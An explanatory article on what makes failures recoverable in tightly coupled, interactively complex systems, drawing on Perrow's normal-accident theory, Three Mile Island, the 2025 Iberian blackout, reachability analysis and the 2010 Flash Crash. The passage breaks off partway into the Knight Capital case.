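# Recoverability of failures in tightly coupled, interactively complex systems

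## Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

In the study of accidents, recovery means bringing a failing system back to an acceptable state before a specified loss occurs, or restoring its function afterwards. Engineers expect parts to fail and plan for it. For example, a second pump takes over from the first, a valve isolates a leaking pipe, or an operator responds to an alarm. These measures are usually enough, but in some systems a small fault has grown into a large and permanent loss while trained people were at the controls and the backup equipment was running.

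The best-known explanation comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow wrote a paper for the official investigators on the organisations involved. He argued that the way a system's parts connect can prevent recovery from a failure even when the parts are good and the operators competent. In his view, a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) credit Perrow with identifying the two properties but call his conclusion that such accidents are inevitable overly pessimistic.

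### The two properties

Interactive complexity is the potential of a system's parts to interact in sequences that are unplanned and either not visible or not immediately understood. Its opposite is linear interaction, in which steps follow an expected order. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A breakdown in the middle of the line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a single fault can upset both stages at once, leaving operators with two sets of symptoms mixed together.

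Complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Building fighter aircraft is difficult, yet he classes it as linear. He also counts an interaction as linear if it is unplanned but obvious. For example, a crane operator who sees the hook fail above a boiler knows exactly what will happen next. Linear interactions predominate in all systems, and the difference between systems is one of degree. A course review of *Normal Accidents* from Ohio University puts the systems most prone to trouble at perhaps 90 percent linear and others at 99 percent.

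One of Perrow's cases shows the harm that the remaining few percent can cause. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, going up the Mississippi near New Orleans, scraped a submerged wreck that some charts put in the wrong place. By chance, the gash was where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and flowed faster, then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo tank and engine room were close together but not connected by design, and the crew had no way to know that a slight jar to the hull had joined them. Perrow lists proximity as one source of complexity, along with feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that give only indirect information, and processes that people do not fully understand.

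Tight coupling means that there is little slack, time or substitution between parts, so that a disturbance in one quickly affects the others. *Normal Accidents* gives these marks of it:

- Delays are not possible. The process cannot stand by until somebody attends to it. Many chemical reactions are almost instantaneous.
- The order of the steps is fixed.
- Only one method reaches the goal. A carmaker can change materials or contract out a subsystem, whereas a hydroelectric dam offers few alternatives.
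- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled factory can turn out some bad product and reject it later without stopping.
- Buffers, backups and substitutes must be in the design, because somebody has to have thought of them beforehand.

The last mark bears most directly on recovery. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise with whatever is at hand. In a tightly coupled one, they depend largely on the aids the designers provided, such as a nuclear plant's emergency coolant pumps, and those aids match the failures the designers imagined. Loose coupling does not guarantee safety, however. Perrow notes that designers who sense this room to improvise tend to leave out even quite obvious safety devices.

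Interactive complexity and tight coupling are not entirely independent. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, treated them as one property, writing of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", and distinguished them only in his later book. Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, since a part with many close links can affect the rest of the system in more ways. The distinction is still useful because complexity makes it harder to see what is going wrong, while tight coupling leaves less time to find out.

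### Component-failure accidents and system accidents

Perrow reserves the word "accident" for damage to a subsystem or to the whole system. If the trouble stays within a single part or unit, such as one valve or one steam generator, he calls it an incident. He divides accidents into two kinds. In a component-failure accident, one or more failures follow each other in an anticipated sequence, as when a part breaks and what depends on it breaks too. A system accident, or normal accident, comes from "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", each of them possibly minor. Both kinds begin with the failure of a part, but they differ in whether designers and properly trained operators could have anticipated how the failures combined.

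Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, and he writes that the word is "not a statement of frequency". He compares them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. By his estimates, as reported in the Ohio University review, system accidents are rare. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He judged about 10 percent of these to be accidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents to be system accidents. That comes to some 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, nearly all without serious consequences.

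The category is also narrower than its fame suggests. It excludes the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow attributes each of these to large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and calls them clearly avoidable. The theory concerns the accidents that would remain if everyone did the job properly, so it does not explain most disasters.

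### The chart

Perrow crosses the two properties in a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex along one axis and coupling from loose to tight along the other. The axes carry no units, and a system's place on them is a judgement of degree. One example from each quarter:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
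| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A post office has one job, its steps are easy to follow, and a late sack of mail can go out the next day. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it recovers easily from failures because another teacher can take a class and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow expects system accidents in systems like nuclear plants, which combine hidden interactions with processes that cannot be delayed.

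When part of a dam gives way, everyone understands what is happening, but they may still be unable to correct it. Perrow classes this as a component-failure accident because the failure is understood. Tight coupling can therefore make a failure impossible to repair even when the system is not complex. In a complex system, people may also not know what to repair.

Systems can also move on the chart. Air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it once was because narrow fixed routes and rules on the distance between aircraft added slack. Perrow thought many production processes started out complex and tightly coupled and became less so as people gained experience with them. He doubted that redesign would be enough for a few systems with great catastrophic potential, and proposed abandoning them.

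### Three Mile Island

The accident that prompted the theory took place in a reactor with two water loops. The primary loop, kept under high pressure so that its water does not boil, carries heat from the core to steam generators. There the heat boils water in the secondary loop, producing steam that drives the turbine. Normal cooling of the core requires both loops to work.

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island began to stop while the plant was at 97 percent power. According to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the safety system had shut down the turbine and generator two seconds later. The trigger was probably about a cup of water that leaked from a seal and produced a false control signal. John Kemeny (1979), who chaired the commission, described the start of the accident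 as "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*.

Emergency pumps came on to replace the lost feedwater, as the designers intended, but they pumped against two closed valves, which maintenance staff had shut for a test two days earlier and not reopened. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that tags hanging on the control panel covered the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The operators took about eight minutes, until nearly 4:09, to discover the closed valves and open them. In this make of reactor, the steam generators can boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow gives 15 and 30 minutes for two other firms' designs.

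Meanwhile, eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods had gone into the core and halted the chain reaction, but the products of fission kept decaying and giving off heat. *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, a chapter published by the National Academies, equates the remaining heat with that of a 55-megawatt reactor and notes that it "cannot be turned off". The tight coupling here came from physics, so nobody could pause the plant to think.

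The heat could not escape through the steam generators, so it raised the pressure in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. When the pressure had dropped, the valve received a signal to close but stuck open. All this happened within 13 seconds of the first pump failure, before 4:01. Radioactive cooling water then drained from the primary loop for 140 minutes.

The operators did not see the leak because a lamp on their panel indicated that the valve was closed. The lamp had been added because the same valve had failed once before in this reactor, but it showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Readings from the drain pipe below the valve provided a second check, but they were no longer reliable because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

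Emergency pumps then started to inject cold water at high pressure, which the reactor needed. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, so the operators watched the pressuriser, a surge tank that normally holds water below and steam above and cushions the loop against shocks. The pressuriser's level should have fallen if the loop was losing water, but it was rising because water in the core was turning to steam. The operators had been trained to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, since a full tank absorbs no shocks and pipes may burst. They therefore cut the injection back to about half, which did more than any other step to damage the core. Later they also had to shut off the main coolant pumps because steam bubbles threatened to wreck them. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the total, escaped, and the core overheated.

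For hours the control room produced more signals than anyone could sort. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch alarms off, and the computer printout at one point ran an hour and a half behind events. The leak ended at about 6:20 a.m. Perrow, in his encyclopedia entry, credits the insight of a new arrival, some two hours into the accident, with saving the rest of the core. The commission found the operators "oblivious" for more than four hours to the threat of uncovering the core. Hydrogen, produced when the hot metal around the fuel reacted with water, later burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure to about half of what the building was meant to withstand. One operator said in testimony about a pressure spike, "we kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument malfunction". One supervisor believed on the Wednesday morning that the core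 was badly damaged but told nobody at the plant. Most of the staff and visiting experts reached that view late on Thursday or early on Friday, and some company officials only the following week.

The containment building held, and the plant avoided a disastrous release of radioactivity, although some radioactive gas escaped. More than half of the core melted, but this took years to come to light. Perrow's 1981 article still treats a melted core as something that might have happened. The Department of Energy did not disclose that some of the fuel had melted until February 1985, according to a review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985).

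Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, denied that this was a system accident. It said that one valve had failed and that the operators did not use the plant's means of dealing with the failure. The President's Commission also named operator action as the major cause. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also supported his view, tracing the human errors to the design of the equipment, the presentation of information, the procedures and the training. The strongest point in his favour came from a member of the President's Commission, who noted that operators must decide whether to cut back the injection before they can know that cutting it back is wrong. After the accident, the builder issued new instructions that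 favoured keeping the injection on. Several months later these proved dangerous at another plant, and experts revised them back towards the old ones.

Perrow's own evidence makes it harder to call the interaction at Three Mile Island unanticipated. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back the injection too. An engineer at another utility had also described the sequence in a memo that reached the regulator sixteen months before Three Mile Island. The interaction was therefore unanticipated only by the people who had to act on it. Perrow replies, fairly, that such warnings stand out from thousands of others only in hindsight, but this means that whether an interaction is "unanticipated" depends on who knew what as much as on the machine. Davis-Besse also shows the value of slack. That reactor was running at about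 9 percent of capacity, and its operators found and bypassed the faulty valve before the core was damaged.

### What Perrow claims about recovery

Perrow argues early in *Normal Accidents* that if a complex system is also tightly coupled, recovery from the first disturbance "is not possible; it will spread quickly and irretrievably for at least some time". The rest of his argument depends on this claim. He adds that the operators or the safety systems may make matters worse, because for a while nobody knows what the problem is.

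Three Mile Island and the *Dauntless Colocotronis* both support the second part. The tanker's crew turned water hoses on an oil fire, which spread the oil and broke it into finer, more flammable drops. A trained fire party later came aboard with proper equipment, opened a door, met a series of explosions and shut it again. They thought gas from the oil had caused the explosions and gave up on that part of the ship. The actual cause was three small, nearly empty gas tanks stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat. Perrow argues that the hidden interactions that start an accident can also mislead the people trying to end it.

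It is also unclear who should intervene. Tight coupling favours central control, since events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, but complexity favours control by the operators nearest the fault, who have the best chance of understanding an unusual combination of small failures. Perrow doubts that an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised at once, and finds no clear solution short of massive redesign.

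As for the first part, the two halves of the sentence do not quite agree. "Not possible" is absolute, whereas "for at least some time" is weaker than "never", and the weaker version fits the cases. Improvised recovery did happen at Three Mile Island, even though the plant was tightly coupled. It included the newcomer's insight and the use of two pumps to keep coolant moving, though neither pump was designed to cool a core or survive intense radiation. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the water could circulate without it. The operators had no effective control over the accident between 4:00 and about 6:20 that morning. They lost half the core because of those 140 minutes, but recovery came in time to save the other half.

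## What makes a failure recoverable

Whether the operators at Three Mile Island recovered from the accident depends on what they were trying to save. The containment building held, so for the people living nearby, they did recover. But the reactor never ran again, which was close to a total loss for the plant's owner.

Calling a failure "recoverable" requires specifying what people want restored, who will act, with what means, by when and at what cost. Ecologists had the same problem with "resilience", a system's capacity to undergo disturbance and keep working. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) makes resilience depend on the system's present state, the objective, the expected disturbances, the cost of restoration, the available controls and the time scale. In its example, phosphorus from farms turns a clear lake murky. A town that drinks the water counts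 this as a failure, but farmers can still use the lake as a sink for surplus nutrients.

Whether a failure counts as recoverable can depend on the deadline alone. *Resilience basins of complex systems*, a 2021 paper on power grids, distinguishes systems that gradually approach their old level with no deadline from those that recover completely in finite time, and it allows a further limit on the losses that build up during recovery. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) takes a more general approach, in which the analyst specifies "recovery regimes", the future paths of states and actions that count as acceptable.

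### Kinds of recovery

Containment stops a failure from spreading but does not repair what has already failed. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal blacked out completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting. A small area of south-west France had brief disruptions, but the rest of Europe was not significantly affected because, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the wider European grid automatically separated from the failing part. This separation did not restore power in Spain and Portugal.

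Restoring function means bringing the service back, whether or not everything returns to its earlier condition. To restore power, Spanish and Portuguese grid operators had to begin with black-start units, power stations that can start without an outside supply, and some failed. The trade site Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight separate islands of live network by 15:30. Operators then joined the islands to each other and to the neighbouring grids, restoring the full transmission network in Portugal at 00:22 and in Spain at 04:00.

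Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, as when a writer opens last night's backup of a damaged document and loses the morning's work. Compensation is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one without erasing it. When a shop refunds a mistaken charge, both the charge and the refund stay on the customer's statement. Replacement provides a substitute for something that stays lost, as when a utility installs a new transformer after the old one burns out.

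Each kind of recovery has its own requirements. Rollback requires a recorded state and a way to return to it, and a melted reactor core cannot be restored to its earlier state. Compensation works only where something else can make up for the loss, and replacement requires a spare.

### Restored systems and irreversible harm

The Iberian grid was restored within a day, but the blackout killed people. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) cite eight reported deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four were from carbon monoxide poisoning or fires, which are dangers when people improvise heat, light and power at home.

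The full toll is less certain. Konstantinoudis and Riou compared actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicted for a week without a blackout. They found 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95 percent credible interval of 28 to 300, and no clear excess in Portugal. Over the whole week the Spanish figure fell to 72, with an interval from well below zero to 319. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with an interval that includes zero. They cautioned that Spain's monitoring system cannot attribute deaths to a cause and that similar excesses had appeared in earlier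 years.

The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States had a larger measured effect. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, cites about 90 excess deaths in New York City, an increase of 28 percent. But the distinction does not depend on these estimates, because operators restored the system in Iberia and the eight reported deaths there are still irreversible harm.

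The opposite also happens, as at Three Mile Island. An analyst therefore has to ask separately whether a system can work again and whether its failure will do permanent harm in the meantime. The time available to restore the system can be very different from the time available to prevent harm. A power grid may be recoverable after a night-long outage, but a patient on a ventilator may have only as long as the battery lasts.

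### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which some available action still avoids the stated loss. The point of no return is the boundary of that set. If *x* is the state of the system, *F* the set of states that count as the loss, and *T* the period of interest, then:

R(T) = { x : whatever the disturbance, some available course of action keeps the system out of F until T }

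Control engineers usually calculate the complement, the set of states from which recovery is no longer possible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two aircraft, where *F* contains every state in which they are less than five miles apart. The backward reachable set contains the states from which a disturbance can push the system into *F* at the end of a given period despite the best possible control. Since a collision halfway through the period is just as bad, safety analysts generally prefer the backward reachable tube, which covers entry into *F* at any time within the period. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same definition.

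The calculation treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game. It first gives each state a number, *g*, for its distance from *F*, with negative values inside *F*. Working backwards in time, it then finds the value of *g* that results if the controller always acts to maximize *g* and the disturbance always acts to minimize it. The disturbance can respond instantly to each control, so the result holds for the worst case. The controller can still avoid the loss if the resulting value is positive, but not if it is negative. At zero, on the boundary, the optimal control will only "barely" miss *F*, as Bansal and colleagues put it, so any error or delay there leads to the loss.

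Over an unlimited period, the states outside the tube form what *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the largest safe control invariant set. If the system starts inside this set, a controller can keep it there indefinitely. This is hard to guarantee with moving obstacles, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, a paper on robot motion, states that ensuring safety forever is not possible in general. A claim that a state is recoverable should therefore specify the period it covers.

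Roboticists apply the same idea to collisions. *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot will eventually collide with something whatever path it follows, so a state with even one collision-free path doesn't count. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses this definition for aircraft in mountains, and treats the current state as safe if the aircraft can fly at least one path that never hits the ground.

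LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the collision. In another example, a small plane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no manoeuvre can get it through, the plane is lost even before it enters, once it passes the last position from which the pilot could have turned away.

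A third line of work, viability theory, studies how to keep a system within limits, and two of its terms match the two halves of recovery. The viability kernel contains the states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits and so prevents the loss. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the capture basin as the states from which the system can reach a chosen target. If the target is normal operation, the basin includes failed states from which function can still return. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) makes a similar calculation for emergency landings to identify the regions of flight that are still controllably safe.

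Few real systems have such a map. Standard methods calculate values on a grid of states, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision. For a power grid or a chemical plant, the recoverable set is mostly an aid to clear thinking, and engineers use time as a simpler measure.

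### Time needed and time available

A failing system left alone moves towards the point of no return. People or machines can save it only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action ≤ time available

Action here means everything from the first movement of a switch until the system responds. The time available ends at the point of no return, which may come well before the loss.

The process industries call a closely related quantity the process safety time. *Configuring the safety program*, from a Siemens manual for industrial controllers, defines it as how long a process can be "left to its own devices" without becoming dangerous. The manual requires a safety function's maximum response time to be shorter than this, and engineers must always assume that maximum. Soponpalarom (2026), in *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a Chevron conference presentation, applies the same rule to leaks and pressure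 surges, where protective layers reduce risk only if they respond faster than the process deteriorates.

Human operators have less than the whole period to respond, because an alarm sounds only after something has gone wrong. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines *Operator Response Time* as the time between the alarm and the point when action is required to prevent the consequences. A late alarm shortens the operator's time even if the process deteriorates no faster.

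Nuclear engineers have compared the time operators have with the time they need in particular accidents. A study for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, used a computer model of a two-loop reactor to find the latest moment at which operators could act and still meet the safety criteria. For a loss of normal feedwater, the event that began the Three Mile Island accident, the study found that operators had more time than they needed. Operators at Three Mile Island had too little time, because the steam generators could boil dry before anyone found the closed valves.

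Both sides of the inequality vary, because crews differ in speed and leaks differ in size. The NRC has therefore also funded work on estimating the probability that operators will need more time than they have. Such an estimate suits people better than the Siemens rule does, because a confused operator, unlike an electronic circuit, may have no maximum response time.

### The braking example

A car makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It is travelling at speed *v* when an obstacle appears. During the reaction time *t* it covers a distance *vt* at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate *a*, taking *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The car can stop if the distance to the obstacle is at least

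vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a vehicle travels 25 m while braking. The rest of its stopping distance depends on how long the driver or the machine takes to start braking.

| Time before braking | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 25 m | 29 m |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 25 m | 55 m |
| 10 s | 200 m | 25 m | 225 m |

The middle row describes an ordinary attentive driver. With the obstacle 55 m away, this driver would hit it in 2.75 seconds at constant speed, but reaches the point of no return in 1.5 seconds. A driver who starts braking half a second after that point still hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

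The last row shows a driver who needs ten seconds to work out what is wrong. The car, the brakes and the road are the same, but the driver can stop in time only if the obstacle is at least 225 m away. Slower diagnosis has shrunk the recoverable set, and interactive complexity has the same effect because it lengthens diagnosis. One remedy is slack, which here means driving more slowly. To stop within 55 m despite the delay, the driver would have to travel at about 19 km/h.

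An automatic brake that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop the car within 29 m, so it prevents the crashes that the attentive driver would have at distances between 29 m and 55 m. Fast automation can make more failures recoverable, and the Iberian blackout suggests that this matters outside cars too. According to heise, the trouble escalated to a complete blackout within 90 seconds, partly for lack of automation. Few control rooms could diagnose an unfamiliar fault in that time. Heise also reports that an automatic separation protected the rest of Europe.

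Automation can shorten the reaction time, but it cannot bring the stopping distance below 25 m, because the remaining distance depends on the brakes and the road. The formula also assumes that the driver or automated system has identified the obstacle correctly. At Three Mile Island, a faster controller relying on the misleading valve lamp would only have taken the wrong action sooner.

### Hard cases

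Sometimes an action would save the system but nobody present can take it. A valve may need two people when only one is on shift, or the only engineer who understands the fault may be asleep at home. Whether the failure is recoverable then depends on what "available" means in the definition. An NRC report on human reliability lists sufficient time, sufficient manpower and available cues among its criteria for a feasible operator action. By that standard, the state is unrecoverable for this crew, though it might be recoverable for a better-staffed one.

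Recovery also depends on what the operators know. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the means to stop the leak but did not know about it. The mathematical definitions of recoverability leave out this problem. In the equations of Bansal and colleagues, the optimal control depends on the exact state of the system, so the controller must know that state. A recoverable set calculated this way is therefore an upper limit on what anyone could save. A real crew can save less, but better instruments or training can narrow the gap without any change to the machinery.

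Other failures are recoverable, but at too high a cost. An owner could rebuild almost any wrecked car, but insurers write many off because the repair would cost more than the car is worth. In Martin's treatment, the cost of recovery is zero if the lake never leaves its acceptable state, finite if managers can restore it within the chosen period, and infinite if they cannot.

She also shows that much depends on what people will accept. In one version of her model, farmers refuse even a brief loss of profit, so managers cannot cut phosphorus below a fixed level. In another, farmers accept a temporary loss, and the best policy is to cut deeper for a while, which clears the water sooner. A better offer can make a recovery feasible when the obstacle is expense rather than impossibility.

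The most troublesome case is a point of no return that people pass without seeing anything. The lake again supplies an example. Let *P* be the phosphorus in the water and *L* the amount flowing in each year. With the values Martin uses, the lake changes according to

dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

The middle term is the phosphorus leaving the water, at a rate set by *b*. The last term is the phosphorus returning from the sediment, which is negligible in clear water and rises steeply as *P* nears 1. If *b* is 2, the lake clears as soon as inputs fall. If *b* is 0.8, it clears only after managers cut inputs well below the level at which it turned murky. If *b* is 0.4, the sediment can keep the water murky even if inputs stop.

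Suppose that the water looks clear while *P* is below 0.5, and that regulators can reduce *L* by at most 0.1 a year because farms take time to change. The equation shows that a lake with *b* at 0.4, an inflow of 1 and no phosphorus in the water is already too late to save. Even if regulators cut the inflow as fast as they can from the first day, *P* passes 0.5 in about seven months, while the inflow is still above 0.9. *P* then keeps rising until the sediment releases enough phosphorus to keep it high, and the lake never clears.

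The water in this lake is still clean when it passes the point of no return, so a test of the water alone would find nothing wrong. Detecting the danger also requires knowing the inflow and how slowly it can be reduced. Martin found that more of the clear states are safe if regulators can cut inputs faster. But even regulators who can act quickly will start too late if they wait for the water to turn murky.

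## How complexity and coupling take away the chance to recover

Interactive complexity and tight coupling can leave people with too little time, or no means, to recover from a failure. They do so through four mechanisms:

- Lost time. Where there is little slack between parts, a disturbance reaches the next part before anybody has dealt with it, so the point of no return comes sooner.
- Slow diagnosis. In a complex system the symptoms may appear far from the fault, or several faults may mix their symptoms together, so people take longer to work out what is wrong.
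- Shared dependence. The failure disables the means of repair because both rely on the same thing. A pump for draining a flooded basement is useless if its motor stands in the water.
- Mistaken intervention. People or automatic safeguards act on a wrong picture of the trouble and make it worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the cooling water.

Tight coupling causes both lost time and shared dependence, because it means a lack of substitutes as well as time. Complexity causes slow diagnosis. Mistaken intervention usually requires both complexity and tight coupling, because people are most likely to act on a wrong explanation when the right one is hard to find and they cannot wait for it.

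### Why lost time and slow diagnosis are worse together

Suppose the crew of a chemical plant has 60 minutes to deal with an ordinary fault and needs 15. Tighter coupling would cut the time available to 20 minutes, and greater complexity would raise the time needed to 50.

| | Crew needs 15 minutes | Crew needs 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **60 minutes available** | 45 minutes to spare | 10 minutes to spare |
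| **20 minutes available** | 5 minutes to spare | 30 minutes too late |

The crew can cope with a fault that is fast or one that is obscure, but not with one that is both. An engineer who tested the plant against each kind separately would find it safe and miss this danger.

Many failures do more harm the longer they last, with no single deadline for recovery. If losses mount at *r* dollars a minute and the crew stops them after *T* minutes, the total loss is *rT*. Coupling tends to raise *r*, and complexity tends to raise *T*. Doubling either one doubles the loss, and doubling both quadruples it.

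Tight coupling can also slow diagnosis. People can stop a loosely coupled process, test one explanation and start again if it proves wrong. When coupling is tight, new faults and alarms arrive while they are still working on the old ones, and testing an explanation is risky.

However, complexity matters much less if the response does not depend on a diagnosis. A fuse, for example, cuts the current regardless of what made it rise. The cases below differ largely in whether anyone had prepared such a response.

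### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *What Caused Flash Crash* (Drum, 2010) quotes a summary of their final report, which found only a single firm hedging its investments "in an aggressive and abrupt manner", with no market manipulation. The firm was selling about $4 billion of E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

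FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's automated program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In the same period, all the sellers with longer-term reasons to trade sold a net total of about 80,000, while buyers of the same kind bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, passed contracts back and forth among themselves.

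Many investors also had stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. These couple investors tightly, because each forced sale can lower the price enough to force the next. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, had software that halted E-Mini trading when stop-loss orders were about to move the price more than six points in either direction. It halted trading at 2:45:28 for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and then rose.

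The original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, and regulators did not publish their final report until almost five months later. The recovery therefore did not depend on removing the cause or finding it. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' explanation that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters. The timing fits this explanation, although a single episode cannot show that buyers would have stayed away without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

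Recovery was harder in the share market, where many exchanges and other venues trade the same shares at once. They had circuit breakers to halt the whole market, which the fall did not trigger, but no common pause for a single share. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in shares that were moving too fast, but orders could go to other venues, where there might be fewer buyers. CME Group, the parent company of the exchange where E-Minis trade, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed. The regulators' preliminary report records disagreement over whether slowing trading on the NYSE had taken buyers out of the market or brought them in.

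WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that many firms that normally stood ready to buy held back once safety thresholds in their own systems took effect. Each threshold protected the firm that had set it, but together they removed buyers the market needed. Some sell orders then met "stub quotes", token prices as low as a cent that dealers post to satisfy a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade at them. The result was a mistaken intervention, even though no person made a mistake and each safeguard responded correctly to the part of the market it covered.

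About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 p.m. price. The rest fell further, some to a penny. The brewer Boston Beer, for example, fell from $56 to as low as one cent and closed at $55.82 (Los Angeles Times, *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies*, 2010).

Prices recovered on their own, but that did not reverse the sales made at the bottom. Late that day the exchanges announced that they would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports more than 20,000 such trades in over 300 securities. If a share was worth $50 at 2:40, a sale at $19 was cancelled, but a sale at $21 stood and the seller lost $29. CME cancelled no trades in stock index futures, so a trader who had bought shares and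 sold futures as a hedge could have the share purchase cancelled while the futures sale stood.

The exchanges chose the 60 percent figure only after the crash. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) criticises the process as "not sufficiently clear or transparent". BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that agreeing on the percentage had delayed the announcement.

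Tight coupling is nearly enough to explain the fall in futures, since traders understand well that heavy selling with few buyers drives prices down. But a sound company's shares came to trade at a cent only because stop-loss orders, stub quotes, the firms' safety thresholds and the separate rules of many venues interacted in a way nobody had planned.

The rules changed within months. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in any S&P 500 share that moved 10 percent or more in five minutes. In September, the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. In an event involving 20 or more securities, for example, only trades at least 30 percent from the reference price would qualify. The trading firm Knight Capital had commented on the proposal, favouring general principles over numerical thresholds.

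### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its accident started in an order router, software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
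- In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody retested the function.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for an NYSE programme that would begin on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
- From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. No second person checked.

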